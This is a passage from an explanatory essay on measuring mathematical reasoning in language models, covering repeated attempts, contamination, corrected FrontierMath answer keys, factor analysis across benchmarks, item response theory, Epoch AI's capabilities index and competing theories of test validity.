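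GPT-5 Pro's results on the old Tier 4 were closer to the second case. It solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and four of the solved problems were the same in both. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the two runs would have had less than one solved problem in common on average. One run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch AI's own software, but that difference should have made the overlap smaller.

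Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a larger test, which ran GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4 and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. The model scored 38%. If it had had even a 10% chance on every problem, ten independent runs would have solved about 65% of them. Most of the problems it failed were therefore probably well beyond it, at least on the old version, where some problems also had wrong answer keys, so more attempts would not have helped.

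GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that uses more computation, also scored 38%, but in a single run with one answer per problem. To get the same score from the ordinary model, a user would have had to pick the right answer from as many as ten for each problem. Picking it is easy if the answers can be checked, as with a formal proof, but otherwise may be as hard as solving the original problem.

Repeated attempts can also make a score stricter, if the model has to succeed every time. A company that uses a model to process invoices cares whether it gets them all right. A model with a 90% chance on each of eight independent invoices gets all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). For most models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, requiring success on every attempt gives a much lower score than requiring at least one success.

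### Wording and familiarity

A model may solve a problem because it can work out the answer, or because it has seen the problem before. Researchers call it contamination when the problem or its solution was in the model's training data. GPT-5's correct answer to one contest question in Omni-MATH is an especially clear sign of contamination. The question asks for the smallest positive whole number that does not appear in any problem on any round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of November 2023, which nobody can work out without the question papers.

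One way to look for contamination is to change the questions and see whether scores fall. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 of the GSM8K school word problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and fell when only the numbers changed. In a harder variant, adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. A typical problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

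These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are more than two years old. The results also mix several effects. Changing the numbers in a question makes a memorised answer useless, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant detail tests whether a model can ignore distractions, which the original question did not test. A lower score therefore shows that the original score did not carry over to similar questions, but not that memorisation was the reason.

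The same difficulty affects IMO-AnswerBench, the final-answer section of IMO-Bench, which uses altered contest problems. The alterations make the score a better guide to performance on unfamiliar problems. To measure how much familiarity had helped, an evaluator would also need scores on the original problems and some evidence that the altered versions were equally hard.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, compared six models' scores on original and rewritten questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six of the subjects in two ways. One version used entirely different words, and the other referred to things indirectly, for instance by describing an event instead of naming it. The models' average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions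 and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

The results varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B lost almost 15 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o lost nothing and scored nearly nine points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals. GPT-4o had written the new versions, which may have helped it. In mathematics the average loss on indirect versions was 5.1 points, but each model answered only about 16 mathematics questions, so the loss amounts to roughly five answers across all six models. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the original questions, when guessing among four options would give 25%. A fault in running the model or reading its answers is a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge.

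Reddy M and Karmakar also looked for more direct signs of memorisation in a larger sample of 513 questions. They searched the web and found close matches to 13.8% of the questions, along with the correct answers. They then hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. This may be a sign of memorisation, since a wrong option could be worded in many ways. But some hidden options can be deduced from the others. If the other three are "both true", "both false" and "only the first is true", a model can infer that the fourth is "only the second is true".

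The study estimates that contamination adds three to five points, but it does so by multiplying accuracy, the share of questions found online and a fixed factor of 0.4. It doesn't compare a model that had seen the questions with one that had not, so it doesn't show how many points contamination actually adds.

### Do the strongest models still depend on familiar questions?

The rewording studies used older models, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would lose accuracy on reworded questions. FrontierMath provides better evidence about familiarity, because its problems are mostly unpublished and OpenAI has access to only some of the solutions. If training on those solutions had helped OpenAI's models, they should do worse on the problems that Epoch AI has kept back.

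Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version of the benchmark. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 20 Tier 4 problems were held back, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but it gives no sign that the model's score depended on exposure to the solutions.

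The Tier 4 results from September 2026 support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%, although its developer, Anthropic, doesn't have OpenAI's special access. Models can evidently reach very high scores on problems that have never been public. They may still do slightly better on familiar problems, but this would be hard to detect when the score is already 95%. Unpublished problems also give no direct evidence of whether a new wording would lower the models' scores, since each problem appears in only one form.

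A new problem can also have a partly old solution. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe contamination as a spectrum, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can count as legitimate research. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a certain Tier 4 problem, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The shortcut is a flaw in the problem if the test is of original reasoning, but finding the preprint is a good result if the test is of whether a model can help a mathematician.

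### Repairs and replacements

Whether a change repairs a criterion depends on what the benchmark's makers meant to measure. Correcting a wrong reference answer is clearly a repair, because nobody intended to reward the wrong answer. Replacing Omni-Judge with a judge that correctly identifies equal formulas is also a repair, because the rule for a correct answer stays the same. Allowing ten attempts instead of one creates a new criterion, because scoring a single attempt was not a mistake.

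Other cases are mixed. Epoch AI raised the token limit on FrontierMath because the old one was cutting models off. This was a repair if the aim was to find out what the models could solve, but for someone comparing models at a fixed cost, the old limit was legitimate and raising it created a different test. The audit also changed the test as well as repairing it. Removing the seven faulty Tier 4 problems slightly changed the selection of mathematics covered, and a corrected problem may be easier or harder than the one its author intended.

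Confusing the two leads to mistakes about progress. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% in July, an apparent gain of 43 points in three months. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 scores 72.5%, so the gain is about 10 points, and most of the apparent improvement came from correcting the benchmark. Over a longer period, better models account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scores 19.5% on the corrected problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on them less than a year later.

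## Do different benchmarks measure one underlying ability?

A single benchmark's score can change so much with its grader or test conditions that evaluators may prefer to look at several benchmarks of the same ability. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. Each benchmark has its own errors, and averaging over many benchmarks should cancel some of them out.

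This works only if the benchmarks measure the same ability. If they do, their scores should correlate more strongly with one another (convergent evidence) than with scores on measures of other abilities (discriminant evidence).

Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The convergent evidence is therefore strong, but the discriminant evidence is weak because a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too.

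Both correlations are probably too high. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and some benchmarks include models released years apart. One has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The invented scores below show how misleading this can be.

| Generation | Mathematics scores of models A, B, C | Coding scores of models A, B, C |
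|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10, 12, 14 | 14, 12, 10 |
| Middle | 40, 42, 44 | 44, 42, 40 |
| Newest | 80, 82, 84 | 84, 82, 80 |

Within each generation, the best model at mathematics is the worst at coding. Yet the rank correlation across all nine models is 0.80, because each generation beats the previous one at both.

### From correlations to hidden abilities

Psychologists use factor analysis to explain the correlations among many tests by a few hidden abilities, called factors. The basic equation is

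*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* lists one system's scores, one per benchmark, and *f* lists that system's hidden abilities. *L* is a table of "loadings", which measure how strongly each ability affects each benchmark score. The error *e* covers everything specific to a single benchmark, such as an unusual answer format.

Suppose a system is 1.5 standard deviations above average in mathematical ability and 0.5 above average in coding ability. A contest mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on mathematical ability and 0.1 on coding ability. The equation predicts a score of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above average. If the actual score is 1.4, the error is 0.15.

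In practice, researchers know only the scores, so they look for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the benchmarks. If a single ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common, two mathematics benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56, like the Olympiad and textbook tests in the earlier example. If they correlate at 0.75 instead, they share something that the general ability doesn't explain, and a second factor for mathematics might account for it.

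An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data, and the researcher names the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher states in advance which benchmarks depend on which abilities, so the data can contradict the theory.

The first such study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), was an exploratory analysis of the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. It found three factors, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K and MATH both loaded on the reasoning factor, which is some evidence that they have more in common with each other than with most other tasks. But 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards of social science.

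In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) ran a confirmatory analysis of 591 models' scores on 12 tests. One general factor affected every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance. A second, narrower factor combined reading and writing with knowledge of particular subjects. Ilić and Gignac had expected the scores to divide into separate abilities resembling those in a theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. The scores didn't divide that way, and quantitative knowledge did not emerge as a factor of its own.

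Studies may disagree partly because they tested different models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the changing population of AI systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounts for at least 58% (0.76²) of the variance between models on each benchmark.

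### Is the general factor just size?

In a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Larger models tend to score higher on most tests. People have no comparable design feature that researchers could look up, so the standard factor equation has no term for one.

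The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects that people swap. Scores on pairs of tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Two tasks that involve remembering details from a list correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

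The standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor, although the analysis used only the models' scores.

Kearns then changed the equation to let each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, so that every tenfold increase in size has the same expected effect. Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, on which extra ability makes little difference to the score of a model that is still guessing or already gets nearly everything right.

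With both changes, the dominant factor split into several. The largest new factor was strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading simple formulas. The second was strongest in detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third was strongest in tasks with many steps and appeared mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by leaving out model size.

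The results don't quite support this, because Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without including size.

| Curve between ability and score | Size included? | Shared variance explained by the two largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% and 16% |
| S-shaped | No | 41% and 37% |
| S-shaped | Yes | 41% and 36% |

The dominant factor had already disappeared before size was added, so the S-shaped curve seems to explain its disappearance. Adding size improved two measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but the S-shaped version without size did best on the measures that assess only fit.

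Model size also leaves much of the correlation between the tasks unexplained. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Differences in training may explain part of the remaining correlation, since two models of the same size can have learned from very different amounts of data.

Even a factor that closely follows model size could be a real ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all correlate because all three increase with age. Vocabulary is still a real ability, but its correlation with arithmetic is poor evidence that the two are one ability. Similarly, the dependence on model size weakens the argument that benchmark scores correlate because they all measure general intelligence, but it doesn't show that larger models lack general ability. Kearns acknowledges that the data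 cannot establish what causes the scores.

Kearns also tested whether the new method predicts scores on unfamiliar tasks, comparing it mainly with a 2024 method by Ruan and colleagues. That method summarises the scores by principal components, weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. Unlike factor analysis, this method doesn't account for errors specific to one benchmark. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to estimate how its scores depended on those abilities, and then predicted the highest 20%.

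| Method | Average squared error | Error on one task, "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's method | 1.16 | 5.88 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 10.09 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 25.29 |

Kearns's method had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task, temporal sequences. The much larger errors from using model size alone are stronger evidence of a real difference, and suggest that scores on other tasks contain useful information about a model that its number of parameters doesn't provide.

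The thesis uses only multiple-choice questions and models from before March 2025, and its tasks were not chosen to represent mathematics. Its results therefore do not establish whether mathematical reasoning is a separate ability. They do show that the number of abilities a researcher finds can depend on the shape of a curve.

### One ability or two in MMLU?

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for separate abilities inside a single benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, usually gives each model one overall score. They analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 questions.

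They used item response theory, which treats each question separately instead of starting from benchmark totals. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* (theta) is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and e is about 2.718. The remaining parameter, *a*, is called discrimination. It determines how sharply the question separates systems just below its difficulty from those just above. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The table gives the results for two questions of difficulty 1.

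| Ability *θ* | Question with *a* = 2 | Question with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 56% |

The question with higher discrimination reveals much more about whether a system's ability is above or below 1. (The equation leaves out guessing, which would raise the 12% to about 34% on a four-option question.)

This equation gives each system a single ability. Paquin and Jain compared it with a version that has two, one for the 19 subjects that MMLU's makers classify as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for the other 38. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. A simpler check based on the scores alone gave 0.977.

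They are confident that the correlation is below 1, and the version with two abilities predicted the answers hidden from it better. The improvement was too consistent to be chance but extremely small. Averaged over the roughly 700,000 hidden answers, it amounts to raising the typical probability given to the correct prediction from, say, 70% to 70.02%.

Paquin and Jain go much further, concluding that MMLU's overall score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts, not how well it reasons. The correlation of 0.965 between STEM ability and ability in the other subjects makes this hard to accept. The two abilities share about 93% of their variance (0.965²), so a model's ability in the other subjects predicts its STEM ability very well. If one were mostly memory for facts and the other mostly reasoning, memory and reasoning would be almost inseparable in these models, and it would make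 little difference which one the overall score emphasised.

The correlation doesn't settle the question, though, because the two groups of subjects don't separate reasoning from recall well. As Paquin and Jain admit, college biology is in the STEM group but demands a lot of recall, while formal logic is in the other group. A better division might produce a lower correlation.

Their other main evidence comes from the wording of the questions. They measured nine features, such as the depth of the reasoning steps and the proportion of words that name people, places or other specific things. Questions with a higher proportion of these words tended to be harder in STEM but not elsewhere, and this was the only difference between the groups that passed their strictest test. All nine features together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. This suggests that STEM questions may be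 hard for partly different reasons than other questions. It doesn't show that answering them takes a separate ability, and Paquin and Jain caution against equating the two claims.

They also considered someone who uses the overall score to choose models for scientific work. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 11 (22%) were not among the top 50 on STEM questions. The full set of models ranges from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion, so the correlation of 0.965 mostly reflects large differences in strength, as on IMO-Bench. Near the top, scores are often so close that a few questions can change the models' order.

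Almost any selection of subjects would have displaced as many models. When Paquin and Jain ranked the models on randomly chosen groups of 19 subjects, the average displacement was 22.4%. Random questions from the whole test, equal in number to the STEM questions, displaced 14.4%. The 22% displacement for STEM is therefore not evidence that STEM is special, and Paquin and Jain say that they do not rely on it to show separate abilities. The displacement still matters in practice. Someone who needs a model for science should look at the science score, whether it differs from the overall score because of a separate ability or chance.

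For about five models in six, ability in STEM and ability in the other subjects differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. A few models had larger gaps. Qwen2-72B, a model tuned for reasoning, was almost 0.9 standard deviations better at STEM.

### If every benchmark rises together

If the same models lead on nearly every benchmark, arguing about which benchmark best measures mathematical reasoning may seem pointless. An evaluator could use the cheapest one or combine them all. Epoch AI currently combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

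Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* (alpha) is the steepness of the curve. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

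This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model X was tested only on the easier benchmark and scores 73%, which corresponds to a capability of 0.5. Model Y scores 88% on it, which corresponds to a capability of 1. Y also scores 12% on the harder benchmark, which means that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Model Z was tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 2. Z is therefore 1.5 units above X.

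The calculation assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say that this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest assumption would work. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average.

The index also predicts how long a task models can complete, measured by the time the task takes people, which is a result from outside those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks is useful, although newer models do better on both the index and task length, which makes a strong relationship easier to find.

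So the objection is largely right when the models differ a lot. Almost any serious benchmark will rank a leading model of 2026 above one from 2023. The choice of benchmark matters much more when comparing the leading models with each other. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch AI calculated the index from software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra's index for mathematics was 170, a record at the time.

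According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics index of 170 means that Astra did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as we would expect of a model with a general index of 170. Its general index is lower because it did less well on other benchmarks.

Differences of this kind can persist over several generations. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models have done better in software engineering and worse in mathematics than expected from their general index, though for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the shortfall in mathematics was less than a point. A new model can also be better than its predecessor at one skill and worse at another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that on long office projects GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6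 Sol, but presented the results less well.

### Rankings, levels and causes

High correlations support conclusions about which model is better, but not about how good either is. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record index of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The number has no meaning by itself, because Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

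Differences between index values are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. In both cases, how much ability a given rise represents depends on the assumptions behind the scale.

The index can predict a model's percentage score on a benchmark only after someone has tested models on that benchmark to estimate its difficulty and steepness. For a new criterion, such as expert-graded proofs in linear algebra, the index might correctly predict that Fable 5.2 will beat GPT-5, but not whether it will prove 30% of the theorems or 95%. A university that wants to use the model to mark homework needs to know the percentage.

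Correlations can also fail to reveal a weakness that all models share. Factor analysis explains differences between models, so an ability that none of them has cannot appear as a factor. If every model scored zero on questions that require inventing a new concept, their scores on those questions would not correlate with their scores on any other benchmark, and scores on the other benchmarks could still correlate perfectly with each other.

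High correlations between benchmarks also don't show why models succeed. If larger models remembered more of the benchmark questions that had leaked into their training data, they would score higher on every affected benchmark, and the benchmarks would correlate more strongly without any improvement in reasoning. Score differences caused by something other than the ability being measured, known as construct-irrelevant variance, can therefore produce convergent evidence if the same cause affects all the tests.

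Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two broader explanations that fit the correlations about equally well. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability in turn and the scores still rise together.

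The difference would matter for tasks that developers have not worked on. In a deep world, a model that improves at contest mathematics and coding should also improve at an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, whereas in a contingent world it might not improve there until its developer collected suitable training data.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Its analysis of the scores behind the index found one general component, which accounts for about half of the variance, and a much weaker second one. Models that rank high on the second component are good at carrying out tasks over many steps but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which fits their developer Anthropic's focus on coding and other practical tasks. This pattern would be hard to explain if improving one ability improved all the others equally.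 But the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not consider it strong evidence.

Epoch AI scales its separate indices for mathematics and coding to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so comparing them cannot show whether progress in one has been faster than in the other.

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual, has not leaked into training data and was not part of what developers planned for, then checking whether its scores follow the general component. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. The choice of benchmark could also bias the result, because tests that the best models do badly on tend to get the most attention.

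## Does a score need a real ability behind it?

Correlations between benchmarks do not show whether one underlying ability produces a model's scores or its developer has improved many separate skills. Measurement theorists disagree about whether an evaluator must know this before saying that a model can reason. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, quote textbooks that define validity in incompatible ways, and they see no sign that the experts are converging.

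Suppose a model scores 95% on a set of contest problems, and someone concludes that it has mathematical reasoning. The table shows what this conclusion means under each of five positions.

| Position | What the conclusion amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalism | The model scores high on this test | Only a mistake in carrying out the test |
| Practical view | The score predicts something the user cares about | The prediction fails |
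| Nomological account | The model's scores on many tests fit a theory of mathematical reasoning | The scores don't fit the theory |
| Inferential account | There is enough evidence to interpret the score this way for a given purpose | A gap in the argument from the score to the conclusion |
| Causal account | The model has a real attribute that produces its scores | Something else produces the scores, such as memorised solutions |

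### Doing without a hidden ability

Operationalism comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. If an evaluator defines mathematical reasoning as accuracy on certain contest problems, the construct and the criterion are the same, so nobody can object that the problems leave out part of mathematical reasoning.

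The drawback of strict operationalism is that every new test defines a new ability. Final-answer tests, graded proofs and Lean proofs would measure three different abilities that share a name. A strict operationalist also could not say that FrontierMath became a better test when Epoch AI corrected its answer key in 2026. The wrong answers were part of the procedure that defined the ability, so the old version measured that ability perfectly.

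Cronbach and Meehl argue that merging two tests whose results have the same properties, in order to reduce the number of abilities, is safe only if the tests correlate so highly that neither picks up any reliable differences of its own. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unshared (1 − 0.9²), though some of that may be noise. They also note that researchers usually mean more by a word than one procedure can capture. Someone studying hunger as the body's need for food will not accept "hours since the last meal" as a definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

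A user who cares only about results doesn't need to know whether a score has a real ability behind it. According to Newton and Shaw, many early testers judged a test meant for prediction ultimately by how well it predicted, whether or not it measured anything. An engineering firm could judge mathematics benchmarks the same way, by checking whether the scores predict how many errors models make in the firm's own calculations, without ever mentioning mathematical reasoning.

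This works as long as the firm's models and tasks resemble those it has already checked. Cronbach and Meehl compare the test user to a counsellor, who often has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody knows how it correlates with test scores. One of their examples is a personality scale developed using patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. High scores also predicted dropping out of school, and professional actors scored high too. No single outcome covers all three groups, but clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed these results because they had a rough theory of what it measured.

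The 2007 proposal by the education researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen is closer to operationalism than to the practical view, with which they are sometimes associated. It moves questions about a test's usefulness out of validity and into a separate category. In a reply, *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), the measurement theorist Michael Kane accepts that operational definitions can support conclusions about how well people perform a kind of task, but not richer ones. Test developers who choose such a narrow interpretation should therefore label the test accordingly. For a contest benchmark, the label might be "competition problems, final answers".

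### Meaning, evidence or cause

The nomological account defines a construct by its place in a network of relations. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with temperature. People first called objects hot because of how they felt. They then found that a column of mercury expands when things feel hotter, that observers agree well about its height, and that it gives nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material. Eventually a theory of invisible moving particles explained why heat makes mercury expand. That theory also connects different kinds of measurement, so physicists can now compare the temperature of the sun with that of a gas in a room, even though they measure the two in completely different ways.

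Graded proofs and final answers could both measure mathematical reasoning in the same sense, but only if a theory explained how each depends on that ability and the scores behaved as the theory predicts.

In the inferential account, which Messick and Kane developed, an evaluator sets out the steps from the score to the conclusion and looks for evidence for each one, without having to decide what the ability is made of. Whether the score justifies the conclusion depends on how people will use it. A score of 95% might justify saying that a model "has mathematical reasoning" when a school is choosing a homework tutor, but not when a university is deciding whether the model can supervise research.

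Evaluators still have to know what they are making inferences about. Kane himself accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Salaudeen and colleagues combine them in their framework for AI evaluation.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter, causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this account, researchers should study how the attribute affects the answers, not how the test correlates with other tests. If models score differently on a benchmark of contest problems only because some have memorised more solutions, the benchmark does not measure reasoning, however closely its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks.

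Part of this dispute is only about the word "validity". Newton and Shaw explain that a test can be valid on the causal definition and still be biased or unreliable. A mathematics benchmark whose grader made random mistakes on a fifth of the answers could still be valid in this sense, since reasoning would still cause some of the differences in scores. Most evaluators would call it a bad test and mean much the same thing by that. The real disagreement is over whether "mathematical reasoning" can be a legitimate description of a model even if researchers never find anything inside it that corresponds to the term. It can on the nomological account, but not on the causal one.

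### Freiesleben's defence of networks

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the nomological account suits language models best. His main objection to the causal account is that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three replies to this objection.

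A defender of the causal account could look for the ability inside the model. Researchers have found internal components behind some behaviour, mostly narrow things such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. Alternatively, the defender could conclude that benchmarks don't measure abilities in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words such as "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. Finally, the defender could say that an ability is just a kind of behaviour. But a model's success on logic puzzles does not cause its success on algebra problems, so this option leaves only a pattern of relations, which is what the nomological account started with.

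The reply about internal components may be stronger than Freiesleben allows. Researchers can switch off part of a model and repeat the same test, which they cannot do with a person. So models may be easier than people to test against the causal account's standard, although no mathematics benchmark currently meets it.

Borsboom objects that networks supply only a meaning and don't pick out a real thing. He and his co-authors wrote that few psychological terms, if any, can be "unambiguously identified in this way". For example, if a theory says only that reasoning goes with good working memory and has nothing to do with emotional intelligence, many different attributes could fit that description. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to give the same people many tests. Evaluators can easily give a language model hundreds, and each result could rule out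 some of the possible attributes.

That is true only if the additional tests give evaluators new information. Most benchmarks rank models in much the same order, so the hundredth benchmark may rule out very little.

Borsboom and his co-authors also wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben partly concedes this. If a real ability does cause the scores, he argues, it should produce the expected correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. If there is no such ability, finding them still gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. This is a reasonable defence, but "this model has mathematical reasoning" then means something more modest, roughly that the model's scores relate to one another as they would if it had the ability. Another common cause, such as model size, might produce similar correlations.

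### From a theory of abilities to a benchmark

Freiesleben advises researchers to draw up the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, he starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades.

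None of the broad abilities in CHC theory is called mathematical reasoning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, with separate entries for fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and quantitative knowledge. Inventing a proof relies heavily on fluid reasoning, while remembering the quadratic formula uses quantitative knowledge. An evaluator who starts from CHC theory therefore has to decide how much of each "mathematical reasoning" should include.

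The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the network. The evaluator lists the tasks that make up the ability, gives them weights and states how the ability should relate to others. For reasoning, the tasks might be continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Reasoning should go with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. One question might ask for the next number in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21). The questions should represent the task and be absent from the models' training data. The scores should agree with those from other benchmarks of the same task and predict any outside result for which people will use them.
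3. Combine the task scores and check the correlations. If sequences count for 50%, syllogisms for 30% and planning for 20%, a model that scores 90%, 80% and 50% on them gets 79% for reasoning. The evaluator calculates this score for many models and compares it with their scores for other abilities.
4. Resolve any conflicts. If the correlations don't match the network, the evaluator revises the task benchmarks, the network or both.

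The last step is the hardest, because a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. But an evaluator who always blames the benchmarks will never discover that the human theory doesn't fit models. The prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence are independent is likely to fail, because models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at most others.

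He starts from a human theory because people will understand the word "reasoning" as they do when they talk about one another. He accepts that the network for models may be different. Some researchers reject the top level of CHC theory even for people. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports the view of one of them, Lupyan, that intelligence tests capture only the values and conditions of a particular culture. Secondary-school students who pass calculus today can do what people a few hundred years ago could not, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent. A rise in models' mathematics scores could likewise come from better teaching material, without any general gain in intelligence.

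### Do human tests work on models?

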